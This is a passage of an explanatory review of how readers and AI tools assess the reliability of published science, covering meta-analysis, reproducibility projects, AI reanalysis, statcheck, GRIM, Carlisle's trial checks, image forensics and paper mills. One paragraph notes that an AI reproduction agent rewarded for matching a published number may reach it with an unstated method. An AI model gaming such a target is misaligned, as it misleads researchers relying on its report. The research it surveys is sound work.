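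The older papers gave some reasons for doubt. The studies were small, research groups contradicted one another, and each study had many outcomes and subgroups from which to choose. But the strongest reason came from genome-wide scans, which showed that a very large number of variants each contribute a tiny amount to the risk of depression. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* explains that this makes it unlikely that any single common variant has a large and consistent effect. A careful reader in 2005 could have doubted the candidate genes but could not have known that the effects were so small, because nobody had yet measured them.

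### Laboratory evidence for precognition

In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing future events. Almost no scientist believes people can do this, so the experiments show what happens when results are pooled for a claim that is very probably false.

Bartoš and colleagues pooled the nine experiments under different assumptions about bias. They report Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit models with an effect than models without one.

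| Corrections included | Bayes factor for precognition | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selection models in which journals favour significant results in either direction | 98 | 0.15 |
| The same, plus models in which journals favour results in the expected direction | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| PET and PEESE only | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| All of the above | 0.48 | 0.04 |

The same data gave a Bayes factor of 98, which is strong evidence for precognition, and one of 0.23, which is moderate evidence against it. The combined analysis leaves the question open and finds strong evidence of publication bias. Used alone, PET gave a significant effect of −0.18, which is in the opposite direction from what precognition predicts.

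Pooling experiments made the evidence for precognition look stronger. In 2015 Bem and three co-authors combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories in 14 countries and found an effect size of 0.09, with a p-value of about one in ten billion. If precognition does not exist, selective reporting and flexible analysis can produce an effect that large from nothing, which is a reason to be wary of pooled effects of similar size on more plausible topics. Kekecs and colleagues (2023) repeated one of Bem's experiments with more than 2,000 participants, using a plan that supporters and sceptics had agreed beforehand. Participants guessed correctly 49.9% of the time, compared with 53.1% in the original and 50% by chance.

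A sensible reader did not need to wait for that experiment, because the possibility of a shared error limits how much agreement between studies can support a claim. If there is a 10% chance that a shared fault would make the studies agree on a false claim, their agreement can multiply the odds of the claim by at most ten. A claim that started with a one-in-a-million chance of being true would still have only about a one-in-100,000 chance after 90 experiments agreed, whatever their combined p-value. This reasoning is much less helpful for candidate genes, because they were plausible before anyone tested them.

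### Predicting robust facts from thousands of papers

Meta-analysis combines evidence on one claim at a time, but Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans examined 51,292 claims in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (2019). Each claim stated that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. The claims came from 3,363 papers in a curated database, and the researchers checked them against LINCS L1000, a programme that had measured how thousands of compounds change gene activity in human cells.

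Claims that appeared in one paper matched the new measurements 19% more often than chance. Claims supported by several papers matched 45.5% more often than chance, with a wide uncertainty range of 22% to 74%. These gains are modest, partly because the L1000 measurements are themselves noisy and often came from different cells than the original experiments. Agreement between papers was informative, as in the comparison of meta-analyses with replications, but far less so than the textbook calculation for independent studies implies.

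Claims also held up better when they came from separate teams using varied methods than when they came from groups that shared authors and used similar methods. This is what we should expect if overlapping groups make the same errors. Readers can use this pattern to judge claims, because papers list their authors and describe their methods. But only 2,493 of the 51,292 claims, about 5%, had two or more published findings to pool.

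Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans used this to predict which claims are robust in *Prediction of robust scientific facts from literature* (2022). They extracted claims about which genes regulate which others and combined the findings with Bayes' rule, weighting each by the scientific and social circumstances in which it arose. Findings were most likely to hold up when the research had a narrow scientific focus but involved a wide range of people and institutions. They report that the weighted literature predicts robust claims accurately. However, learning such weights requires remeasuring many claims, and few fields have a dataset like L1000.

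### Searching papers for contradictions

Language models can now combine papers in a different way, by comparing their claims and listing the conflicts. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024), Skarlinski and colleagues used PaperQA2, a system that searches the literature and reads the relevant papers, to check the claims in randomly selected biology papers. It reported an average of 2.3 contradictions per paper, and human experts agreed with 70% of them, or about 1.6 per paper. A busy specialist would probably never notice most of these.

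A contradiction between papers, like a failed replication, lowers confidence in their findings without showing which paper is wrong. Sometimes a later paper with a better method resolves the contradiction, as happened with the *18-wheeler* gene in fruit flies.

The search can also find a conflict only if someone has published the opposing result. In the drug and gene database, supporting findings outnumbered opposing ones by about 14 to 1. More capable models than those of 2024 should miss fewer conflicts and raise fewer false alarms, but they cannot find a conflict with an unpublished null result, or between papers that agree because they all relied on the same faulty inhibitor.

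## Rerunning the original analysis on existing data and code

When papers conflict, their data can sometimes show which one to believe. If the researchers have published their dataset and analysis code, someone working only from existing research can rerun the code, check it for mistakes, and try other reasonable analyses to see whether the conclusion holds.

### How often a rerun gives the published numbers

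SCORE, whose replications succeeded for about half of the papers tested, also checked reproducibility. *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences* (Gay, Miske and colleagues, 2026) started from 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. According to Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, the original researchers had made their data available for only 24% of the papers, and both data and code for 20%. The team had 182 datasets, including some obtained in other ways, such as rebuilding them from the original source, and assessed 143. Counting each paper once, 53.6% were precisely reproducible and 73.5% were at least approximately so.

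"Approximately" is a loose standard. It covers any effect within 15% of the original and any p-value within 0.05, so a result that moved from p = 0.04 to p = 0.08 would pass even though it was no longer statistically significant. Even by this standard, the team confirmed the results of only about 105 of the 600 papers, or 18%. The team had no dataset for 418 of the others.

Code made a large difference. The University of Stirling's *Landmark study shows data sharing key to reproducibility* gives rates of 88% for approximate and 75% for precise reproduction when both data and code were available. When analysts had to reconstruct the dataset, for example by trying to select the same respondents from a public survey, precise reproduction fell to 11%. The 11% is weak evidence against those papers, because the analysts may have excluded different people or the source may have changed since. The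 88% may also overstate the benefit of sharing code, since researchers who share their code may be more careful to begin with.

Gay and colleagues found higher rates in political science and economics, in more recent papers, and in journals that require researchers to share data. A reader can check a paper's field, date and journal policy without opening a dataset, so these help in judging even papers whose data are missing.

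Shared data and code do not always work. *Reproducible analytical pipelines for healthcare discrete‑event simulation* describes an in-house review of 24 papers at the *Quarterly Journal of Political Science*. The code for only four ran easily without error, and 58% of the papers produced results that differed from those reported. The review led to recommendations such as listing the software versions used and fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. Many of the problems therefore probably came from carelessly prepared files, which a patient analyst can often repair.

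The Institute for Replication, which organises researchers to rerun and vary published analyses, has done this on a large scale for leading economics and political science journals. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) covers 110 papers. More than 85% were fully reproducible, well above SCORE's rate, probably in part because such journals tend to have stricter rules on sharing. Leaving aside trivial faults such as broken file paths, the teams found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers. Rerunning faulty code gives the same faulty answer, so a fully reproducible paper can still contain mistakes, which come to light when somebody reads or changes the code. The teams also ran 5,511 alternative analyses, and the original result held in about 70% of them.

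### Coding errors and disputed choices

Reanalysis has overturned some influential work. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (Kubota, Yakura and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baggerly and Coombes (2009) reconstructed the calculations behind several gene-expression signatures, patterns of gene activity that were supposed to guide cancer treatment. Baggerly and Coombes found misaligned samples and mislabelled data that invalidated key conclusions and in some cases put patients at risk. They worked from existing data, so a reasoner confined to the literature could have done the same with the same files.

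In a better-known case, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported in 2010 that growth is sharply lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. The claim became central to debates about austerity. In a reanalysis published in 2014, Herndon, a graduate student, and his co-authors traced the result to a spreadsheet error, the selective exclusion of available data and an unconventional weighting of the observations. Correcting these problems weakened the result substantially.

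The spreadsheet error is clearly a mistake, but the choice of weighting is partly a matter of judgement. Suppose one country spends a single year above the debt threshold and its economy shrinks by 8%, while another spends 19 years above it and grows by 2% a year. The average is −3% if each country gets equal weight and +1.5% if each year does. An economist could defend the first method because years within one country are not independent, or the second because a single year says little about a country. Recomputing both averages does not settle which one answers the question. Kubota and colleagues mention similar arguments over how economists coded colonial-era variables in research on the origins of national wealth. A reasoner can reliably report how far a conclusion depends on such a choice, but needs a separate argument to claim that the original choice was wrong.

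### Data leakage in machine learning

Studies that use machine learning are prone to an error called data leakage. A researcher normally trains a model on one part of the data and measures its accuracy on another part, which stands in for new cases. Leakage occurs when the model gets information during training that it would not have in real use, which makes it look more accurate than it is. A model that has learned nothing useful for answering a yes-or-no question about patients is right half the time. If 20% of the test patients also appear in the training data and the model has memorised them, it will score 60%.

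Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies that predict civil wars, in which researchers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, an older statistical method. All of these claims failed because of leakage, and the complex models were not substantially better once they corrected it. One team, for example, had filled gaps in its records using the training and test data together, which let information pass between them.

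Kapoor and Narayanan judged that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. Rerunning the code unchanged would have missed them too, because it would have returned the same inflated accuracy. To find them, an analyst has to follow the data through the code, separate the training and test sets properly and measure the accuracy again. A reasoner with the data and code can do that, and may be able to correct the result as well as reject it.

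### Different analysts, same data

Even an analysis without errors is only one of several that the researchers could have chosen. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 analysts reanalysed 100 studies from SCORE's sample, with at least five people on each study. Each analyst had the paper, the data and one claim to test in whatever way they thought best. SCORE had already removed studies whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce.

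Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found an effect in the opposite direction. Effect sizes agreed less often than conclusions did, with 34% within 0.05 of the original on the scale of Cohen's d (a standardised mean difference) and 57% within 0.20.

All the analysts supported the original claim in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half of them did in 80. If every claim had been equally robust, with each analyst having a 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all have supported the claim in about 22 studies, and a majority would have in about 88. The actual results are more spread out, which suggests that some claims hold up under almost any sensible analysis while others depend on the one originally chosen. Several independent reanalyses can therefore help to distinguish robust claims from fragile ones.

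Lack of skill does not seem to explain the disagreements. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise highly differed from the original about as often as the rest, though few rated themselves low. Larger samples didn't reduce disagreement either, since the choice of which variables to include matters as much with 10,000 people as with 100. Study design did seem to matter. Nearly half of the experimental studies got unanimous support, compared with less than a third of the observational ones, perhaps because an experiment leaves fewer variables to choose from.

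The project may understate the problem, because the analysts had read the original papers and this may have led them to use the same methods. It may also overstate it, because some analysts may have wanted to find something new. Each study had about five analyses, so Aczel and colleagues do not know how much of the range of defensible results they captured.

### AI systems as analysts

Recruiting hundreds of people to reanalyse 100 studies is slow, but language models can now write and run the statistical code. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave 180 SCORE studies to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. For each study, the model received the paper, a dataset and a one-sentence claim, but not the original code. It tested the claim five times in an isolated computing environment, starting from scratch each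 time. The researchers capped each run at $5, so the 900 runs in the main analysis cost at most $4,500 in model use.

The model produced no usable effect size for 11 studies. In the other 169, it reached the original conclusion 80% of the time and came within 0.05 of the original effect size 24% of the time. Some of these studies had only data from a later replication available, so a mismatch in those may mean that the effect was smaller in the new sample. In 82 of the studies that Aczel's analysts had also examined, most of which had the original data, the results were closer to the published ones.

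| Agreement with the original study (82 studies) | Claude Opus 4.7 | Human analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size within 0.05 | 40% | 28% |
| Effect size within 0.20 | 65% | 66% |
| Same conclusion | 95% | 83% |

Holtdirk and colleagues warn against reading this as a win for the model, because its instructions may have kept it closer to the original analysis, while the human analysts were free to follow their own approach. The model's effect sizes correlated moderately with the published ones (0.46) and hardly at all with the average human reanalysis (0.11). A model that tends to reproduce the published number is less useful for testing whether a result is robust than the table suggests.

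The model may also have seen some of the studies during training. When Holtdirk and colleagues asked it for effect sizes without the data, they found no sign of recall, and they found no sign of copying in its reasoning. They accept that earlier exposure could still have helped in subtler ways. Removing the methods section, or everything but the abstract, barely changed the results, which suggests the model worked mainly from the claim and the structure of the dataset. The 24% is not comparable with SCORE's 53.6% for precise reproduction, because the model designed its own analysis rather than repeating the original one.

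Some errors were crude. In nine runs, the model reported a sum of ranks from a statistical test, 15, as a z-score, which produced an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. The researchers caught this because they checked every effect above 10, but that check would have missed a similar error that produced an effect of 0.6 instead of 0.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 gave similar overall results, with 34% and 31% of effect sizes within 0.05.

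AI has a weaker record at finding mistakes in someone else's analysis than at writing a fresh one. Brodeur and co-workers compared how well teams without AI, teams assisted by AI and teams led by AI checked social science papers. Kubota and colleagues report that the AI-led teams were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors, especially where the code ran but handled the data in a conceptually wrong way. The experiment dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

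Kubota and colleagues try to improve on this with a system that reads a paper, writes code, compares the output with the published table and revises the code until the two match closely. They tested it on a 1996 paper in cultural sociology. When the results don't match, the report of differences can reveal an error or a step the researchers never described. A match after many attempts deserves less trust, because a program rewarded for reaching a published number may do so with a method the original researchers did not use. If the published number is wrong, the program could even reproduce the mistake.

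### What a successful rerun can show

A successful rerun shows that the reported number follows from the data and the stated analysis, which rules out typing errors and some undisclosed steps. If several different analyses agree, the result is also less likely to depend on a lucky choice of method. But every analysis uses the same measurements, so if the sample showed a large difference by chance, or a third factor produced the association, all of the reruns will have the same problem. Invented data can also pass, though Kubota and colleagues note that people who fabricate data usually keep the raw files to themselves.

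Effect sizes fell less in reanalyses than in replications. In Aczel's project, the median effect fell by about a fifth, from 0.43 in the original papers to 0.35 in the reanalyses. In SCORE's replications, the median correlation fell by 60%. The two projects covered different papers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reanalysis misses most of the exaggeration because it was already in the data or in the choice of which studies to publish.

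Reruns also support too many findings to separate those that will replicate from those that won't. Suppose that half of a set of claims would replicate and that an AI system's reanalysis supports 95% of the whole set, as Claude's did in the 82 studies. Even if every claim it rejected would fail to replicate, only 53% of those it supported would replicate. An analyst who supported 74% of the claims could raise this to 68% at best. Requiring five analysts to agree could in principle raise it further, but if only 34 claims in 100 passed, this rule would also reject at least 16 of the 50 that would replicate.

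## Detecting error and fraud from a paper's own numbers and images

Most papers are published without the data needed to rerun their analyses, but readers can still check whether the printed statistics and figures conflict in ways that reveal a mistake.

### Recalculating p-values with statcheck

Psychologists usually report a test in a standard form, such as t(28) = 1.80, p = 0.04. Here 1.80 is the test statistic and 28 is the degrees of freedom, a number that depends on the sample size. Together they determine the p-value, so anyone can recalculate it. In this case the recalculated value is about 0.08, which is not significant.

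A free program called statcheck finds results in this form, recalculates each p-value and flags mismatches. It allows for rounding. A reported t of 2.0 could have been rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, so with 28 degrees of freedom the program accepts "p < 0.05", even though a t of exactly 2.0 gives 0.055.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found readable results in 16,695 of them. About half of those contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic, and one in eight contained a serious mismatch, meaning one that changed whether the result was significant. Of the individual p-values, 9.7% were mismatched and 1.4% seriously so, according to *Research practices and statistical reporting quality in 250 economic psychology master's theses*.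 Serious mismatches were more common among results reported as significant, which may reflect a bias towards significance.

A mismatch normally means that at least one of the three numbers is wrong, though it is often impossible to tell which without the raw data. Some mismatches are not errors. The researcher in the example may have run a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value to 0.04. The program accepts this if the article contains a term such as "one-tailed" and flags it otherwise. It also flags p-values that researchers have properly raised to allow for multiple tests, but it does not detect when a needed correction is missing. *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology* also reports that the program can misread results, for example when an article has a comma in place of a decimal point.

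Because most reported p-values are correct, even a few false alarms make up a large share of statcheck's flags. According to a summary hosted by EPFL, a reanalysis of the developers' own validation data found that 60.4% of flags were correct and that the program caught about 52% of all real mismatches, counting as missed those in results it could not read. Its overall accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 95.4% for assuming that every result was consistent. The German Psychological Society (2016) complained that entries on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers, were hard to remove even after a statcheck flag turned out to be false. Böschen (2024) tested the program on 187 short pieces of text and concluded, as his title states, that *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*.

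These are good reasons not to accuse anyone because of a flag alone, but a reader can usually check a flag against the article in a few minutes. In a sample of 49 articles, statcheck detected only 67.5% of the results that people had extracted by hand, and it missed most of those in tables. Using a language model to extract the results first can help. Pleunes did this in a 2025 thesis and detected 98.4% of the results in one set of articles. However, better extraction won't expose a researcher who ran 20 tests and reported only the one with p = 0.03, because that p-value matches its test.

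### Means and samples that cannot exist

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average of whole numbers is possible for the sample size. Suppose 23 people rate a product from 1 to 7 in whole numbers and the paper reports a mean of 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 79 gives a mean of 3.43 and a total of 80 gives 3.48, so a mean of 3.45 is impossible. With 23 people, only 23 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so the test would catch about 77% of means made up at random. It catches fewer as samples grow, and with 100 people or more it cannot rule out any mean reported to two decimals.

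James Heathers and Nick Brown, who developed the test, examined 260 psychology articles for a 2017 paper and could apply it to 71 of them. Of those 71, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean. They obtained the data for nine of the 36 and found a reporting error in every one.

Some means that look impossible have harmless explanations. If one of the 23 people skipped the question, 22 ratings that add up to 76 have a mean of 3.45. If each person's score is the average of three ratings, there are 69 ratings, and a total of 238 also gives a mean of 3.45. To apply the test, the reader therefore needs to know exactly how many people answered and how the researchers calculated the score.

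SPRITE, by the same two researchers, also uses the standard deviation. It searches for sets of whole numbers that fit the reported mean, standard deviation and sample size. Suppose 20 people use the 1-to-7 scale, and the paper gives a mean of 6.50 and a standard deviation of 1.54. Only one sample fits, with eighteen answers of 7 and two of 2. That would make sense if two people had read the scale backwards, but not if the paper describes a gradual range of opinion. Most summaries fit many different samples, and then SPRITE shows only what the data could have looked like. Both tests need only the paper, as Enago's *Here's How You Can Identify Errors in Your Research Data* points out.

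### Trial groups that are too alike or too different

In a randomised trial, chance alone should decide how the groups differ before treatment begins, so the p-values for baseline differences, such as those in age or weight, should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, calculates a p-value for each baseline measurement and combines them into one for the whole trial. The combined p-value can show that the groups are unusually alike even when no single similarity is unusual. If chance would produce a larger difference 80% of the time for one measurement, the similarity is not suspicious, but if the same is true of ten independent measurements, the probability of groups so alike is about 0.4%.

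In 2012 Carlisle used this approach on the trials of another anaesthetist, Yoshitaka Fujii, and an investigation led to the retraction of 172 papers. He then applied it to 5,087 trials from eight journals in *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017). By chance, 10% of trials should have a combined p-value within 0.05 of either end of the range. The figure was 15.2% for unretracted trials and 43% for the 72 retracted ones. Flagged trials were therefore more likely to have been retracted, but chance alone would account for about two-thirds of the flags on unretracted trials. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes nearly all the chance flags, but only eight of the 72 retracted trials met it, seven of them Fujii's.

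Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, tried the method on 568 trials from all areas of medicine and found extreme values in 26.2%. Groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 7.9%, compared with an expected 5% for each.

Reporting errors explain part of this. Researchers sometimes give the standard error where they mean the standard deviation, which measures the spread between patients. The standard error is much smaller, so the mix-up makes ordinary differences between groups look much larger than they are. Allowing for such mix-ups reduced the share of extreme trials to 20.6%. Measurements can also be correlated. If heavier patients also have larger waists and higher blood pressure, ten similar results are weaker evidence than they would be if the measurements were independent. When Klang and Olsson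 assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the measurements in a trial, the share fell to 9.2%, about what chance would produce. They think a correlation that high is unlikely across a whole trial, but 0.4 was enough to remove the excess of groups that were too alike.

An extreme result can also reflect a real fault other than fraud. The *New England Journal of Medicine* investigated and retracted PREDIMED, a large diet trial, after the method gave a probability below 1 in 10²¹. Carlisle says it is the only case he had found where the cause was not deceit.

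A normal result is no more conclusive than a suspicious one. *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs* found no sign of widespread non-random allocation in trials from spine journals and suggested that readers could generally assume such trials were genuine. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* objects that published data can reveal errors and improbable patterns, but only an investigation can establish their cause, so such checks should not be used to infer the presence or absence of fraud.

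### What summary tables hide

In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (2020), Carlisle also measured how much readers miss when they see only the summary figures. He examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with every patient's measurements. He looked for duplicated data, impossible values and wrong calculations, and called a trial a "zombie" if its false data were bad enough to justify retraction.

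| Trials | Number | False data found | "Zombie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient spreadsheets | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without spreadsheets | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Submitted before March 2019 | 314 | 12 (4%) | 8 (3%) |
| Submitted after March 2019 | 212 | 61 (29%) | 35 (17%) |

The first two rows exaggerate the effect of having the spreadsheet, because Carlisle at first requested a spreadsheet only when a trial looked suspicious. From 2019 the journal routinely requested them from the seven countries that sent it the most trials. The last two rows are a fairer comparison because they cover every submission before and after that change. If false data were equally common in both periods, about 90 of the 314 earlier trials contained some. Carlisle found false data in 12, and he had spreadsheets for eight of those.

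Sorting a spreadsheet the right way can make fabrication obvious. When Carlisle sorted the 536 rows of one trial that the journal had already published by age, height and weight, he saw copied blocks of data. The averages calculated from such rows look ordinary. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a combined baseline p-value above 0.01, so a check of the baseline table at that threshold would have missed them. Occasionally the paper alone was enough to detect false data. In one trial, all 32 reported rates had an even numerator, such as 26 out of 100 patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely, the chance would be about one in four billion.

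These figures depend on one person's judgement. Carlisle knew who had written each trial and where, and says he may have been biased. His category of false data also includes honest mistakes. But he knows he missed some false data, because he sometimes found it only on a second or third look. He noticed repeated sequences of numbers in one trial only at its fourth revision, and its authors then explained that a medical student had made up the data.

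Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, looked for other ways to recognise the bad trials among 209 from the last year of this period. They classed 35 as problematic, or bad enough to retract, and the journal had patient data for all 35. These trials tended to have fewer authors, and all took place at a single centre, but Bramley and colleagues could not otherwise reliably distinguish them from the rest. A standard risk-of-bias assessment rated 34% of the problematic trials as high risk, compared with 44% of the trials with less serious problems. Patient data were openly available for only six of the 209 trials.

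Carlisle suggests that people who pool trials should test how the answer changes when they remove a third of the trials at random. A reader could do this without patient data. The test shows how far a conclusion depends on a few trials, but if false trials mostly favour the treatment, the average result will stay too high however often the reader repeats it.

### Duplicated images

Much of laboratory biology relies mainly on photographs as evidence, often of cells or of western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. If two panels with different labels contain the same picture, at least one label is wrong. Bik, Casadevall and Fang (2016), in *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, inspected the images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals by eye. They found problematic figures in 3.8% of the papers, at least half of which had features suggesting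 deliberate manipulation. The rest could be mistakes, such as inserting the wrong file.

Rates vary widely between journals and fields. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* cites 6.1% for papers in the journal *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, 19% for laboratory studies of depression and more than 25% for a sample from the journal *Bioengineered*. It found a rate of 40% in animal studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of stroke, though this includes other kinds of problem. Given this variation, 3.8% is a poor estimate for any particular field, although some of the differences may come from how thoroughly people checked and which papers they chose.

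Journals now use software to detect duplicated images. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* describes how the American Society for Microbiology adopted the program to catch images that recur within a manuscript or have appeared in earlier articles. The *Science* journals adopted a similar program, Proofig, in 2024. No human reviewer could compare every image in a manuscript with millions of published ones, but a person can usually confirm a match easily by eye. An editor still has to rule out legitimate repetition, such as a control image used in two comparisons with a note saying so.

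### Generated images

Duplicate detection depends on fabricators reusing images, but an image generator can produce a new blot for every panel, leaving no original to match. Detectors of generated images instead look for traces that the generator leaves. *SciFigDetect* (2026) tested such detectors on scientific figures and found that they did much worse on figures from generators they had not encountered in training. Detectors trained on the output of Nano Banana, Google's image generator, transferred poorly to figures made with OpenAI's GPT models, and vice versa. *GAN-Blot* (2026) offers a controlled set of synthetic western blots for developing forensic methods. However, a reader checking a suspect figure seldom knows which generator might have made it, so a pass from a detector is weak evidence that the image is real.

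### AI systems that read whole papers

A language model can look for many kinds of mistake at once, including faulty proofs and tables that contradict the text. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a test called SPOT from 83 papers with 91 errors that the original authors had admitted and that had led to a correction or retraction. They left out errors that could be found only with outside material, such as an image copied from another paper. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors in a single reading. It raised about four flags per paper, and only 6.1% of them matched a known error. Within four attempts, o3 found 63% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures, while GPT-4.1, an older type of model, found 44% of the duplicated figures.

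Newer models do better, at least in mathematics. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT. This isn't directly comparable with o3's 21.1%, because it covers only equations and proofs, where o3 also did best. The newer model's training data may also have included the retraction notices. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on mathematics papers that were later corrected by their authors. After reading each paper eight times, the checkers still missed about 40% of the known errors and raised several flags per paper that matched none of them.

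A model can flag a real error that is missing from a benchmark's list. Son and colleagues thought this highly unlikely in their tests of models on SPOT, but a later study gives reason to doubt that. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and examined by hand all 316 mistakes it flagged in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263 of them (83.2%). Most were fairly minor, but the reviewers judged 86 potentially serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader. Under SPOT's scoring, nearly all of the confirmed mistakes would have counted as false alarms, because no author had acknowledged them. The 83.2% may be slightly too high, since the reviewers had built the checker themselves.

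Bianchi and colleagues estimated how much the checker missed by planting 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and it found 60% of them. *FLAWS* (2025) uses the same method with 713 planted errors that undermine a paper's key claims. Planting errors lets researchers measure the share a checker finds, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than those that survive peer review.

Bianchi and colleagues then ran the checker on 2,500 papers from three leading venues for AI research. At the NeurIPS conference, the average number of flagged mistakes rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Adjusting the 2025 figure for false alarms and missed mistakes gives about eight per paper, if the planted mistakes were typical of real ones. Part of the increase may have come from the conference's new requirement to include appendices in the main file, but the number also rose within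 the first ten pages. Across the five years, the checker flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers.

Such a system can check a paper against outside knowledge as well as for internal consistency. In one case, it flagged a paper that gave the size of a public dataset as 30 million pairs when the dataset has about 0.3 million. The checker had no search tool, so it must have learned the correct figure in training. Knowledge from training helps with facts that other people have recorded, but not with the result of an experiment that only one laboratory has run.

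### False papers that pass every check

Reading everything does help expose people who fabricate repeatedly. In his 2017 analysis, Carlisle identified 24 authors who had each published at least two trials with baseline figures that should occur less than once in 100 trials. Journals had retracted trials by only three of them. Bik and colleagues found that researchers with one paper containing problematic images were more likely to have others. Comparing papers can also reveal copying that can't be seen in any one of them. Carlisle had to compare the spreadsheets from three trials by the same authors to discover that the trials shared some patients, whose ages, heights or weights had been changed.

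A careful fabricator can pass all of these checks. Someone could use a random-number function to create 200 imaginary patients, assign them to two groups by chance, add eight points to the treated group's scores and calculate every published figure from the result. The p-values would match their tests, the means would be possible, the groups would differ at baseline as expected by chance, and the patient spreadsheet would contain no copied rows.

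Checking a paper's numbers and images for inconsistencies does not catch a false conclusion drawn from honest data. Researchers correctly reported that OTS167 stops cancer cells from growing, but the drug was acting on something other than MELK, its presumed target. No inconsistency in their numbers would have revealed this.

Passing the checks therefore adds little to a paper's credibility. Suppose 29% of trials contain false data, as Carlisle found once he had many of the spreadsheets, and checks on the published summaries catch one in seven of those without raising any false alarms. A trial that passes still has about a 26% chance of containing false data.

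## Fabricated papers and paper mills in the scientific record

A careful fabricator can pass every check on a single paper. But a paper mill, a business that sells thousands of papers, tends to repeat itself, and comparing its papers with one another reveals the repetition.

### How a mill gets a paper into a journal

Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, describe how mills probably work. A mill takes a template and changes the specialist terms, such as the gene or the type of cancer, then adds invented data or reused images. It sells the paper to researchers who want more publications, and the price can depend on the journal's impact factor. The people listed as authors may never have worked together. One Russian mill sold papers to more than 800 scholars at over 300 universities.

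Peer review ought to stop many of these papers, so some mills work with editors. Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, examined *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. They looked for editors who had accepted unusually many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised on PubPeer. The 45 editors they flagged were 0.25% of the total and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. That share is high partly because retractions were one of the criteria for flagging editors. But one group of these editors, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own papers to each other, and the journal has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted, with nearly identical notices.

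The publisher Hindawi was vulnerable through its special issues, which outside guest editors run. A corrupt guest editor could arrange fake reviews and fill an issue with fraudulent papers, as the blog deevybee (2023) explains. Wiley, which bought Hindawi in 2021, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Addressing paper mills and a way forward for journal security* (2023) that fraudulent outside editors had subverted its processes. In one case, according to Retraction Watch, a professor used a former student's identity and email account to edit special issues of two journals.

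Paper mills also switch journals when a database such as Scopus stops indexing one, because many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, a business that advertises guaranteed publication. Its list of journals grew from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. Scopus later dropped 13 of the 39 indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list (33%), compared with 0.5% of all the journals it indexed. ARDA then replaced a group of the dropped journals with new ones. Some of the papers are easy to spot because they don't fit the journal, such as one on roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care.

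### Formulaic studies of open health data

Papers can be mass-produced from real data. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests of thousands of Americans, and anyone can download the results. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found 341 papers that each used NHANES to link a single factor to a health condition. Researchers published about four of these a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

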